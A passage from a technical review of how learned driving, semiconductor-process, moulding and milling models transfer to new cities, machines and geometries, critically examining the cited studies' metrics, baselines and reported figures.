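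A good part of the Boston model's large error probably lies along the road, as it would if the model planned the wrong speed. The more obvious explanation, that it planned to drive on the wrong side of the road, does not fit the data very well. Its plans were already 3.55 m off at one second and 8.14 m off at three seconds, while a car swerving at the limit of its grip on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) moves only about 3.4 m sideways in its first second. Planned paths need not obey physics, but LAW learned from paths that do. Naeinian and colleagues do not split the error into sideways and forward parts, which would settle the matter.

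They also don't report how well LAW predicted the latent vectors in the new city. They evaluate only the path, and a bad path could come from the encoder or decoder even if the world model's predictions were reasonable, or from bad predictions even if the encoder and decoder worked well.

### What an open-loop score leaves out

These are open-loop scores, which compare a model's output with a recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the system's actions affect what it sees next. The nuScenes test uses recordings of a human driving, so if the model plans a path that drifts towards the kerb, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane. The model never has to recover from its own mistake, so the compounding errors that ruin long rollouts cannot appear.

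The collision rate has a similar weakness. It compares the planned path with the recorded positions of other road users, who can't brake or move over in response to it. A rate of 6.19% therefore doesn't mean that the car would crash on 6% of its trips. Open-loop scores can also penalize good driving. Waiting behind a parked van and pulling around it may both be good choices, but a model that chooses differently from the recorded human gets a large error.

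Many nuScenes scenes are also easy. Li and colleagues called the dataset "overly simplistic" and added a second benchmark with less straight-line driving. Zeng and Dong warn more generally that better open-loop accuracy does not necessarily make closed-loop driving safer.

### Is Boston to Singapore really the harder direction?

Naeinian and colleagues link the asymmetry to Singapore's left-hand traffic, but this cannot explain it alone, because a model moving in either direction has to switch sides of the road. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because Boston supplied more data and the Boston model transferred worse.

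Part of the asymmetry comes from the measure. The study divides a model's error in the new city by its error in the city where it was trained, which mixes the difficulty of the move with the difficulty of the two cities. Comparing the transferred model with a local model on the same streets is fairer. By that measure, the Boston model's error in Singapore is 6.7 times the local model's, and the Singapore model's error in Boston is 1.9 times the local model's. The gap between the two directions remains but is smaller than the gap between the published ratios of 9.77 and 1.28.

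The study also repeated the experiment with 18 other encoder set-ups. The move to Singapore was worse than the move to Boston in 17 of the 19 set-ups, counting the original, when measured by the published ratio. It was worse in only 12 when measured by the error in metres, and the move to Boston was worse in the other seven. Many of the models trained in Singapore already performed so poorly there that moving them to Boston could not make them much worse.

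Each result comes from a single training run, and near-identical models can differ greatly. With one large encoder, LAW's error on the move from Singapore to Boston was 0.78 m when the encoder's weights stayed frozen while the rest of the model trained, and 5.60 m when they could change. The two versions were almost equally good in Singapore (0.70 m and 0.73 m), so a low error in the training city is little guarantee of a low error elsewhere. With differences this large, single runs cannot show that Singapore is inherently the harder destination.

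### Does better pretraining help?

To remedy this, Naeinian and colleagues propose self-supervised pretraining, in which an encoder learns from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in hidden parts of them. They tried MAE, which reconstructs the missing pixels; I-JEPA, which predicts a latent representation of the missing region; and DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose encoder. Some encoders were already pretrained on everyday photographs, and the researchers pretrained others on nuScenes.

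| Encoder | Trained in Boston: error in Boston → Singapore | Trained in Singapore: error in Singapore → Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, labelled photographs | 0.60 → 5.86 m | 0.87 → 1.11 m |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 → 0.95 m | 2.50 → 3.50 m |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square images, fine-tuned | 0.63 → 3.93 m | 0.73 → 0.62 m |
| DINOv2, photographs, fine-tuned | 2.38 → 3.50 m | 3.69 → 3.80 m |

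The second row shows the main result. The Boston model's error grew by a factor of only 1.20, and its error of 0.95 m in Singapore is much lower than 5.86 m. But the same encoder, trained and tested in Singapore, had an error of 2.50 m, nearly three times Swin's. This encoder would be a poor choice for a planner trained on recordings from Singapore.

A near-perfect ratio does not necessarily mean that a model plans well. DINOv2's ratio from Singapore to Boston is 1.03 because its plans were about equally bad in both cities. A planner that ignored its cameras could also have a ratio near 1. In the third row, using square images instead of wide ones, together with fine-tuning, made transfer from Singapore excellent and transfer from Boston bad. None of the 19 set-ups did well in both directions.

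The result is also not clearly zero-shot. The researchers pretrained these encoders on nuScenes driving sequences and describe no step that removed the test city. The encoder behind the 1.20 had therefore apparently been trained on images of Singapore's streets, though without labels or human paths. The experiment is still useful, because a company can collect camera footage in a new city long before it has a working service there. But it tests adaptation with unlabelled data from the target city, and provides little evidence about transfer to a city absent from the encoder's training data.

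The home-city figures are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives the wide-image encoder an error of 1.38 m in Boston and 4.52 m in Singapore, but the main table gives 0.79 m and 2.50 m. For several other self-supervised encoders, the appendix lists the same numbers for the home city as for the transfer, which looks like a copying error. If 1.38 m were correct, the ratio of transfer error to home error would fall from 1.20 to 0.69, meaning the model would perform better in the new city than in its home city.

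### Four cities

Naeinian and colleagues ran a second experiment on NAVSIM, which has recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The system here was TransFuser, a policy that combines cameras with lidar and contains no world model. NAVSIM simulates the car following its planned path and computes

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12,

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. A plan that fails completely on either of the first two scores zero, however comfortable it is. Although the study calls this closed-loop evaluation, the other traffic does not react to the car, so it falls somewhere between the two kinds.

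| Trained in | Training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 h | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 h | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 h | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 h | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 h | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

These scores (out of 100, with a conventional image encoder) suggest that moving between cities has a smaller and less clear effect. In Singapore, the local model came last, behind all three American models, which had learned to drive on the other side of the road. In Pittsburgh, the models from Las Vegas and Boston both beat the local one. The Singapore model scored 17 points lower in Singapore than in Las Vegas, and every other model in the table scored at least 25 points lower, so some cities are harder to score well in.

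Scarce data seems to explain much of this. Adding the other three cities' recordings to the local ones raised the score in Pittsburgh from 52.9 to 75.7 and in Singapore from 41.0 to 59.9. It made no real difference in Las Vegas, which already had most of the data. The Singapore figures come from only 13 test scenes.

NAVSIM also allows a cleaner test of pretraining, because nuScenes has no images from Las Vegas or Pittsburgh. An MAE encoder pretrained on nuScenes (with square images and frozen weights) raised the scores of a camera-only TransFuser trained in Boston from 67.9 to 74.0 in Las Vegas and from 50.0 to 55.8 in Pittsburgh. So pretraining can help in cities missing from the pretraining data. In the lidar version, the same encoder lowered the two scores by 4.6 and 3.0 points. When the lidar version was trained in Singapore, the encoder lowered its average score in the three other cities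 from 48.9 to 33.8.

### Adjusting the model during the drive

LAW's error increased tenfold from Boston to Singapore, but not every model's error grows that much. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore. SparseDrive, a policy without a world model, learns to detect the objects around the car as well as to plan a path. Its error in Boston was 0.61 m, nearly the same as LAW's 0.60 m.

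| Test area | Error before → after adaptation | Collision rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 m | 0.51 → 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 m | 0.45 → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 m | 0.10 → 0.06% |

SparseDrive's error roughly doubled in Singapore. The two studies may select and average frames differently, but that can hardly explain the gap between 1.3 m and 5.86 m. The severity of the failure must depend heavily on the model, and perhaps on luck in training. The collision rate also varied fivefold between districts of the same city, where traffic laws and the side of the road are the same, so "Singapore" is too coarse a description of the driving conditions.

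The right-hand figures come from test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model while it is in use, without labels. The method changes only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters and uses two signals. One pushes the model towards confident object detections. The other compares the car's current position with the position the model recently planned for it to have reached by now. The method keeps an adjustment only if it reduces the gap between these positions, and it restores the model's original weights at the start of each scene.

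Adaptation removed between 10% and 36% of the error that the move had added. This modest gain may overstate what a self-driving car would get, because a human was driving in these recordings. The car's actual position shows where a human driver in Singapore steered it, so the signal amounts to a small, slightly delayed demonstration from the target city. A car that follows its own plan will mostly end up where it planned to be, even if the plan was bad. Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, in which adaptation improved the driving score of all five models, but those tests added noise to simulated camera images and did not involve a new city.

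### Learning from the new city's map

A company usually has a map of a city before it has many recordings of people driving there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a driving policy can adapt to a new city using only the map. The method, NOMAD, uses no learned world model. The policy receives the positions of nearby vehicles and the layout of the road instead of camera images. The tests are closed-loop and run in a simulator, where the policy controls all the moving vehicles. A vehicle succeeds if it comes within two metres of its goal in nine seconds.

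Before any adaptation, a policy trained to imitate Boston drivers succeeded in 55.8% of scenarios in Boston and 42.3% in Singapore. The Singapore policy succeeded in 55.5% of scenarios in Singapore and 36.7% in Boston. Success fell more in the move to Boston, whereas LAW's scores suggest that the move to Singapore does more damage.

The researchers also tested the effect of driving side directly by mirroring the map of Singapore, so that its traffic kept to the right, and running the Boston policy on it again. Success rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. Mirroring Boston for the Singapore policy raised its success from 36.7% to 38.2%. Driving on the wrong side caused some failures, including head-on collisions, but most of the loss has other causes. These policies don't use cameras, so the result may not carry over to LAW, whose encoder also has to interpret mirrored images.

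NOMAD adapts the Boston policy through practice. It places vehicles at random on the target city's lanes, gives each a goal, and controls them all with copies of the same policy. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A penalty for departing too far from the original policy keeps the driving humanlike. After a billion steps of practice, the policies succeeded in 87% to 94% of the Singapore scenarios, compared with 55.5% for a policy that had imitated 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore. They also matched the motion of real drivers there more closely than the Boston policy had.

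| Move | Policy | All failures | Left the road | Collided without leaving the road | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Unadapted | 57.7% | 36.0% | 1.2% | 20.5% |
| Boston to Singapore | NOMAD | 7.7% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Singapore to Boston | Unadapted | 63.3% | 26.9% | 3.1% | 33.3% |
| Singapore to Boston | NOMAD | 13.6% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 9.7% |

The unadapted Boston policy mostly failed by leaving the road. In one example from Wang and colleagues, two of its vehicles drift off one of Singapore's narrower lanes within two and a half seconds. In the other direction, from Singapore to Boston, fewer vehicles left the road and more ran out of time. Lane width may explain the difference, since driving habits learned in wide lanes could be dangerous in narrow ones, while the reverse would only make vehicles slow. However, the experiment did not vary lane width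 on its own.

When the Boston policy practised on Boston's streets instead of Singapore's, its success in Singapore improved much less. This suggests that much of the shift is covariate shift, meaning that the streets have new shapes that the policy can learn to handle once it encounters them.

NOMAD's Singapore results cover only one district, One-North, and the policy was tested on the same road network it had practised on. The researchers also estimated traffic density and speed limits from recorded traffic, though they point out that sensors and road signs could supply the same information. The simulator moves each vehicle exactly as the policy commands, without modelling tyres or brakes, so a slippery road would not affect the score.

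Other drivers' habits are the hardest thing to learn from a map. During practice, a copy of the policy controls every other vehicle, so they all yield as the policy would. When the other vehicles instead replayed real drivers' recorded movements, the success rate fell but stayed well above the unadapted policy's. AdaptiveDriver, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues discuss, does have a learned world model of how other drivers react, but it needs recorded trajectories from the new city to calibrate that model.

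### Changing one thing at a time

Moving a driving model to another city changes many things at once, so it is seldom clear what caused a bad score. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) instead tests one deliberate change at a time, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. It has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic but differ in that one change. The benchmark shows what sort of clue a driving model may have come to rely on, though it does not test moves between cities.

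The researchers tested seven learned driving policies in closed loop. On average, the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value. PlanT 2.0, the best policy on the familiar routes, fell from 85% to 58%. Perception errors cannot explain its drop, because the simulator gives it the exact positions of all objects. A hand-written driving program with the same kind of information succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, confirming that nearly all were solvable.

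Roadworks produced some of the clearest failures. On one set of routes, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane. TransFuser++, a successor of TransFuser, fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign instead. Each model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular object rather than to any obstruction. Cones and warning signs vary from country to country, so such a model could hit a barrier in a new city even if it handled the lanes and traffic there well.

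The drop depended on how the car had to respond to the change. For the four strongest models, the combined score fell by 54% when the right response was one they had rarely practised, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road, by 34% when they had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 7% when they only had to brake for it. Two of the models were more likely to brake for a deer or a zebra than for a pig or a crocodile. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the deer's and zebra's longer legs, which make them look more like pedestrians.

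## Process models moved from one machine to another

Two etching machines of the same make can run the same recipe and log the same sensor readings, yet produce different wafers. Much of the difference comes from properties that the machines do not record.

### Why identical etch chambers drift apart

In plasma etching, electric power turns a gas into a plasma above a silicon wafer. Ions from the plasma knock atoms off the wafer, while reactive gas fragments called radicals remove more material chemically. The recipe sets the gas flow, power, pressure, temperature and duration.

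Some by-products stick to the chamber walls and coat them. Radicals can be lost when they touch a wall, and the share lost depends on the coating. As deposits build up, the same gas flow therefore sends a different supply of radicals to the wafer. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 88 wafers from a deep-etching process. The wafers were processed in lots of 10, and the chamber was not cleaned within a lot, so changes in the chamber accumulated from the first wafer to the tenth.

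Their results suggest that the average depth drifted much less from wafer to wafer than the depth varied across each wafer. Guessing the same average depth for every wafer gave a typical error of 0.4 in the dataset's units, whereas the depth varied by about 3.6 between points on a single wafer.

A wet clean removes the deposits but leaves bare walls, and engineers may have tuned the recipe on coated ones. During the same stop, technicians often replace worn parts such as the ring around the wafer, which changes the electric field near the wafer's edge as it erodes.

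*Deep Learning Regression of VLSI Plasma Etch Metrology* (Kenney, Riggs and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 14 wafers. More than half went through the chamber in close succession. The others went through after a full wet clean and the installation of new parts, and the last few also came from a new supplier lot with slightly smaller layers. This design cannot separate the effect of the clean from that of the new parts. The researchers trained on a mixture of these wafers so that the model would tolerate changes in the chamber, but data from one clean show little about how much the effects of cleaning vary. The raw files held roughly 1,000 variables at 50,000 moments for each wafer, so the model had many readings from very few chamber conditions.

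Inaccurate instruments cause differences that are harder to notice. A gas-flow controller adjusts its valve until its meter shows the set value. Suppose the meters on two chambers both show 100 cm³ per minute, but the second reads 3% high. The second chamber then receives about 97 cm³ per minute, and if the etch rate were proportional to the flow, a trench meant to be 500 nanometres deep would be about 15 nanometres too shallow.

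Power can differ in a similar way. A generator usually measures power at its own output, but cables and circuits absorb some of it before it reaches the plasma. If, for example, one chamber loses 5% and another loses 10%, a recorded 1,000 watts delivers 950 watts to the first plasma and 900 to the second. The actual losses and their effects depend on the equipment and recipe. In both examples, the machines' logs match, and the error is a hidden parameter that the logs don't record.

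### Virtual metrology and chamber matching

Measuring a wafer takes time and sometimes destroys it, so factories measure only a sample. Virtual metrology predicts the quality of the rest from sensor data, and a controller can use those predictions to adjust the recipe for later wafers. A virtual metrology model is narrower than a world model because it predicts the finished wafer's quality without predicting each state along the way. It still depends on the process dynamics, so the shifts that affect a world model also affect it.

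Changing the product alone can cause a large error. Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, cite an etching line that introduced a new product using an existing recipe. Processing time had been weakly associated with etch depth, but the association was strong for the new product. The existing model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34.

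In chamber matching, engineers try to make the machines themselves behave alike. They traditionally compare each chamber with a "golden" reference chamber known to work well. Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* that such a reference is hard to obtain in a commercial factory because parts age, machines run different mixes of recipes, and some receive upgrades that others don't.

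One of their methods instead pools a sensor's readings from all the machines and uses the largest cluster as the reference. In one example, seven machines formed this cluster, three formed another, and each remaining machine was alone in its own. The method finds machines that differ from the majority, but the majority may be wrong. Matching sensor readings also do not guarantee matching wafers, because feedback loops can hold the readings steady while the process changes. The two chambers with different gas meters would fall into the same cluster.

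The scores from the best single-sensor method correlated above 0.95 with the variance of the sensor data. This is weak evidence that the method finds bad chambers, since the scores are based on differences in the same data. A stronger test would compare the scores with wafer measurements.

Unlike equipment matching, which changes the machines, model transfer changes the data or the model. Gentner and Susto (2023), in *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching*, tested transfer between two types of machine running the same etching recipe. The older type had 35 active sensors and about 10,000 samples, and the newer had 55 sensors and about 6,000 samples. A model trained on the older machine could not take the newer machine's data as input directly, so the researchers trained a second network to convert the readings.

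The translator had to produce readings that another network could not distinguish from the older machine's. Translating them back had to recover the originals, and the old model's predictions from the translated readings had to agree with measured wafers. The resulting error on the newer machine was 0.131, compared with 0.128 for a model trained only on that machine. Translation was therefore almost as accurate as the dedicated model, and both approaches used measurements from the newer machine. Translation lets a factory keep one prediction model for both machines, but the factory then has to maintain the translator.

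### Following a process as it drifts

*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, from November 2026, tests whether a model can follow drift by learning from each newly measured wafer. Its method, GRAPE, keeps a linear model fixed and adds two corrections. The first adjusts the weights of features that are correlated with the model's errors. The second is an offset based on recent errors for the same machine and chamber. The offset includes a faster term for sudden shifts, which on its own would halve the remaining error after each measured wafer.

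The researchers used two sets of etching data, one with 899 wafers and the other with 5,798. They trained on the first 25% of each set, chose settings on the next 5%, tested on the next 10%, and kept the last 60% for a final test. The table gives the root-mean-square error and R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the test set's true mean, and negative for predictions worse than that guess.

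| Dataset | Model | Earlier test: error, R² | Later test: error, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed linear model | 0.171, 0.13 | 1.297, −0.60 |
| 1 | GRAPE without offset | 0.172, 0.12 | 1.233, −0.44 |
| 1 | GRAPE | 0.165, 0.19 | 0.210, 0.96 |
| 2 | Fixed linear model | 1.092, −0.48 | 1.138, −0.61 |
| 2 | GRAPE without offset | 1.099, −0.50 | 1.131, −0.59 |
| 2 | GRAPE | 0.766, 0.27 | 0.796, 0.21 |

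On the first dataset, the fixed model's error increased more than sevenfold on the later wafers, while GRAPE's increased by about a quarter. GRAPE's R² rose despite the larger error because the true values varied more than five times as much in the later test, and following their level was enough to explain most of the variance.

Nearly all the improvement came from the offset, so an important baseline is to predict that each wafer will match the last measured one, but the study does not include it. The study also assumes that every wafer's true measurement arrives before the next prediction. If a factory measured one wafer in 20, GRAPE's fast term would need about 80 wafers to remove 94% of a sudden shift.

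The model that Kim and colleagues trained to predict etch depth at 89 points also had more difficulty with the average level than with the pattern around it. They tested the model on lots it had not seen and separated each wafer's average depth from the pattern. The version that predicted the pattern best had a mean squared error of 0.18 for the pattern, compared with 12.91 for assuming a flat wafer. But its error for the average depth was 4.16, compared with 0.16 for guessing a constant.

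Taking the pattern from the model and the average from the constant would have reduced the overall root-mean-square error from about 2.1 to 0.6. The input processing may be partly responsible for the model's error in the average. It rescales each sensor signal by that wafer's own mean and spread, which removes the absolute level. A text prompt supplies those statistics separately, but the model may not have used them well.

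### Giving a fixed model reference wafers

Li and colleagues tried to avoid any retraining. They used TabPFN-3.5, a general-purpose model for tables trained on many synthetic prediction tasks. For each process, they gave it sensor recordings from wafers whose quality had been measured, followed by the recording from a new wafer. TabPFN-3.5 inferred from these examples how the recordings related to quality, without changing its weights. The measured wafers serve a similar purpose to the context that some world models use to infer hidden parameters.

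The study, also from November 2026, covers 3,622 samples from four diffusion conditions, one etching condition and one thin-film condition. TabPFN-3.5 had the lowest average error of the nine models in all six conditions. Its advantage was large in one diffusion condition, with an error of 0.40 against 0.57 for the next-best model, but etching was practically a tie, at 13.36 against 13.39.

TabPFN-3.5's average errors ranged from 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the measured quality. For normally distributed values, always guessing the mean would give an average error of about 80% of the standard deviation. TabPFN-3.5 was therefore much better than guessing the mean in some conditions but only modestly better in others.

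The error also depended on which reference wafers were used. In one diffusion condition, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.79 across random selections of 30 wafers, compared with 0.32 for the full reference pool of 222. The model took 0.8 to 5.4 seconds per wafer to make predictions, while every other model took less than a tenth of a second.

These results do not show whether the approach can cope with drift. Li and colleagues did not arrange the test groups by production date, so the reference wafers could include some made after the test wafer. They chose this design because in a chronological test they could not have told drift from a failure to learn the process. The reference wafers also came from the same process condition as the test wafers. This is therefore not zero-shot transfer, since a factory starting a new process would have to measure some wafers first.

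### A world model for a different product

In injection moulding, a machine forces molten plastic into a mould, and a sensor in the mould records how the pressure changes. Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control*, trained a world model on these pressure curves. An encoder turns each curve into a latent state. Given one curve and a change in the machine's settings, the model predicts the latent state of the resulting curve. Another part of the model compares two curves and estimates which change in settings would lead from one to the other.

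The researchers treat each product as a separate world because the mould and the position of its sensor affect the curve. For two products, they set holding pressure, injection speed and mould temperature to three levels each and recorded 10 cycles for each of the 27 combinations. They trained on the eight most extreme combinations, or 80 curves, and tested on the other 19.

They then pretrained the model on a third product before fine-tuning it on each of the first two. The angle in the table measures how far the model's estimated combination of setting changes was from the right direction, with 0° meaning an exact match. The distance also includes errors in the size of the changes.

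| Product | Angle: without → with pretraining | Distance: without → with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18.22° → 10.61° | 0.31 → 0.17 |
| Second | 12.14° → 23.89° | 0.20 → 0.34 |

The same pretraining nearly halved the errors for one product and increased them by 70% or more for the other. Yan and colleagues suggest that the third product's data were noisy and too different from the second product's. Of the encoder's layers, fine-tuning changed only the last, so it may not have been able to recover features that earlier layers discarded. The experiment provides no way to predict which product would benefit without first collecting data from both.

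Even a correct estimate of the change in settings may not identify the cause of a problem. If a dirty sensor makes the recorded pressure too high, the right response is to clean it. Lowering the machine's pressure would spoil a process that was working properly. The researchers therefore do not propose letting the model control the machine automatically in this application.

### From one milling machine to another

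Milling also involves hidden properties, including the workpiece material. Cutting power is roughly the volume of material removed per second multiplied by the material's specific cutting force, the energy needed to remove a unit of volume. This is typically around 700 N/mm² for aluminium and 2,000 N/mm² for steel, so removing one cubic centimetre per second takes about 0.7 kilowatts in aluminium and 2 kilowatts in steel, even if the commands are identical.

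Wear builds up through use, like deposits in an etch chamber, and usually raises the power further because a blunt edge rubs more against the workpiece. Motors also differ in how much current they draw for the same torque. A motor that produces 1 newton-metre per ampere needs 10 amperes to produce 10 newton-metres, while one that produces half as much torque per ampere needs 20. A model trained to predict current on one machine may therefore be wrong by a constant factor on another.

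In their September 2026 study, Bouaziz and colleagues tested a world model on two complete machines, so they did not isolate the effects of wear, motors or workpieces. The source data cover about eight hours of operation on a five-axis milling machine. The target data cover seven runs totalling about 50 minutes, assuming the controller recorded one reading every two milliseconds. The target has only 10 of the source's 17 sensor channels. Besides the mismatches of 60 and 6 in the commands, the audit also showed that one machine recorded power in watts and the other in kilowatts, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

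The model receives 32 seconds of readings and commands, along with the average commands planned for the period ahead. It predicts the readings 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds later, with an uncertainty for each. It makes all five predictions from the same latent state, without feeding one prediction into the next.

The researchers chose the model using only source data, so they could not pick one because it happened to suit the target data. They specified 20 candidates in advance and scored them on accuracy, calibration, use of commands and tolerance of missing sensors, including a test limited to the 10 shared channels. One candidate led after four training runs each, but another overtook it when the researchers added more runs. They brought the two leaders to seven runs each, froze the winner, and tested it once on the target machine.

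The transferred model had an error of 0.546, measured in standard deviations of each channel in the source training data. This was 17% lower than the 0.654 error of persistence, which assumes that readings stay the same. But the model's R² was only 0.012, so it did barely better than always guessing the target's average reading. That is a demanding comparison for zero-shot transfer, because the average is not available before collecting target data. R² was between 0.035 and 0.055 for predictions up to four seconds ahead, but fell to −0.023 at 8 seconds and −0.059 at 16.

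Two publicly released forecasting models, PatchTST and iTransformer, did better, with errors of 0.503 and 0.498. Both rescale every input window, which the world model did not do. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether the rescaling explained the difference.

### Rescaling each window

The step is called instance normalization, and it treats each sensor channel separately:

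1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the channel's readings over the past 32 seconds.
2. Subtract the mean from each reading and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Predict the future readings on this rescaled scale.
4. Multiply the predictions by the standard deviation and add the mean back.

Suppose a motor's current is 9, 10 and 11 amperes on the source machine and 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 amperes on the target. After rescaling, both sequences become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the model can treat them as the same pattern. If it predicts 1.5 for the next reading, that converts back to 11.2 amperes on the source machine and 4.12 on the target. Rescaling removes a constant difference in level or scale between the machines and needs no target measurements beyond the current window.

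The researchers trained the world model three times with instance normalization and three times without it. NLL in the table stands for negative log-likelihood, which is lower, and therefore better, when the model assigned more probability to what actually happened.

| Method on the target machine | Error | R² | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.654 | −0.42 | |
| World model, original single test | 0.546 | 0.012 | 0.52 |
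| World model, average of three runs | 0.555 | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| World model with instance normalization, average of three runs | 0.495 | 0.19 | 20.6 |
| PatchTST | 0.503 | | |
| iTransformer | 0.498 | | |

Instance normalization closed the gap, mostly by reducing errors in channels whose level differed greatly between the machines. For example, the error in the Z-axis motor current fell from 0.84 to 0.20. The errors in spindle current and torque rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.43 and from 0.60 to 0.67, respectively.

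The large increase in NLL came mainly from moments when a machine had been idle. A stopped spindle gives nearly constant readings, so their standard deviation is almost zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the method adds 0.00001 to the variance, so the standard deviation can't fall below about 0.003. At that minimum, step 4 converts a predicted uncertainty of 1 on the rescaled scale to only 0.003.

That confidence is justified while the spindle remains stopped. But suppose that it starts and the reading changes by 0.1 more than predicted. This modest error is more than 30 times the stated uncertainty. For a normal distribution, the NLL includes the squared error divided by twice the variance:

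0.1² / (2 × 0.00001) = 500

One such prediction in 100 adds 5 to the average NLL. The ordinary error measure hardly reflects this because an error of 0.1 is small on its own. Interval coverage also understates the problem. On the target, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true reading 95.3% of the time without instance normalization and 87.4% with it.

On the source data, instance normalization improved both accuracy and calibration, raising the coverage of the 90% intervals from 77.6% to 86.5% and lowering NLL from 3.02 to 1.49. Anyone choosing between the two versions on source data alone would therefore have chosen the one that was dangerously overconfident on the target.

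Bouaziz and colleagues suggest two fixes, which they have not yet tested: setting a higher minimum for the standard deviation, or using instance normalization for the predicted value but not for its uncertainty. Either might give more realistic uncertainties, but measurements from a stopped spindle contain little information about how much current it will draw when cutting begins. The current depends on the motor, tool and workpiece, and the previous 32 seconds may contain no evidence about any of them.

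### Learning from the target, and using its commands

The researchers also adapted an earlier version of the model to a little target data. They adjusted its predictor and output layer for 50 training steps on the first part of each target run, then tested it on the rest. With 10% of the data, the error fell from 0.612 to 0.540 and R² rose from −0.244 to 0.046. With 20%, the error fell to 0.520 and R² rose to 0.167. Using 5% had no effect because it did not contain a complete 48-second window.

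These figures are promising but preliminary, because the researchers have not yet repeated the experiment with the final model. That model already had an error of 0.546 without any target training, so much of the gain from the first 10% might disappear if they did.

A more serious problem is that the earlier model barely used the commands on the target machine. Replacing the future commands with zeros, or shuffling them, changed its error by less than 0.005. A model that ignores the commands can still forecast steady readings fairly well, but it can't help choose between two cutting speeds. The final model did use the commands on the source machine, where shuffling them raised its error by about 6%, but Bouaziz and colleagues have not tested whether it uses them on the target machine.

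The study also does not show whether training the model to predict latent states helps with transfer. On the source machine, a separate round of latent-state pretraining did not reduce the error, which was 0.813 with it and 0.811 without it. Every version tested on the target machine was trained partly to predict latent states, so there was no version without that objective for comparison. One pair of machines and seven target runs are too few to establish a general rule about transfer in milling. The researchers plan to train on several source machines next, which would let them measure how much of what a model learns is specific to one machine.

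## Transfer to new geometry

A change of shape or layout can move the boundaries in a physical system without changing the laws that govern it. Moving a wall changes where a robot can drive, but not how far each turn of its wheels carries it. Air flows differently around a hatchback than around a saloon, but it obeys the same equations. Even when the laws stay the same, new geometry is often hard for a model to handle, and a common reason is the way the model's inputs describe the shape.

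A prediction is invariant to a feature if changing that feature leaves the prediction unchanged. The predicted distance a robot covers in one step across an open floor should be invariant to which room it is in, while its predicted position on the map should move with the room, a property called equivariance. Invariance helps only when the feature is irrelevant to what is being predicted. For example, a braking model that is invariant to rain will mispredict stopping distances on wet roads.

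### Describing a room to a model

Suppose a robot learns to move along a room that spans 0 to 10 m. Each "forward" command carries it 1 m towards the far wall, or up to the wall if the wall is less than 1 m away. Its owner then moves it to an identical room that spans 20 to 30 m.

If the model's input is the robot's global coordinate x, the rule x′ = min(x + 1, 10) fits the training data perfectly. At x = 24 m in the new room, this rule predicts that the robot will end up at 10 m instead of the correct 25 m. A trained network may have learned a different rule, but the training data contain no examples beyond 10 m, so it has to extrapolate.

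If the input is instead the distance d to the wall ahead, the rule is d′ = max(d − 1, 0). At 24 m in the second room, the wall is 6 m away, as it was at 4 m in the first room, and the rule correctly predicts 5 m. Distances run from 0 to 10 m in both rooms, so this model does not have to extrapolate. Changing rooms is a covariate shift only for the first model.

A third approach describes the whole shape, using a mesh or a distance field. A mesh divides a space or surface into small cells and gives the model the position of each. A distance field covers the space with a fixed grid and records how far each grid point is from the nearest surface, usually with opposite signs inside and outside solid objects. Both can represent a pillar or an alcove that a few distances would miss. Neither automatically removes the room's location, so a mesh whose coordinates run from 20 to 30 causes the same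 extrapolation as before unless it is centred first.

More detail about the shape does not always help. In *Geometry Matters*, Rabeh, Herron and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the flow around complicated objects in a closed box with a sliding lid, using either distance fields or binary masks, which record only whether a point is inside an object. A Fourier neural operator, a network that processes spatial frequencies, had about 2.6 times as much squared error with the mask as with the distance field. For scOT-T, a vision transformer, the error was about 1.6 times as high with the distance field as with the mask.

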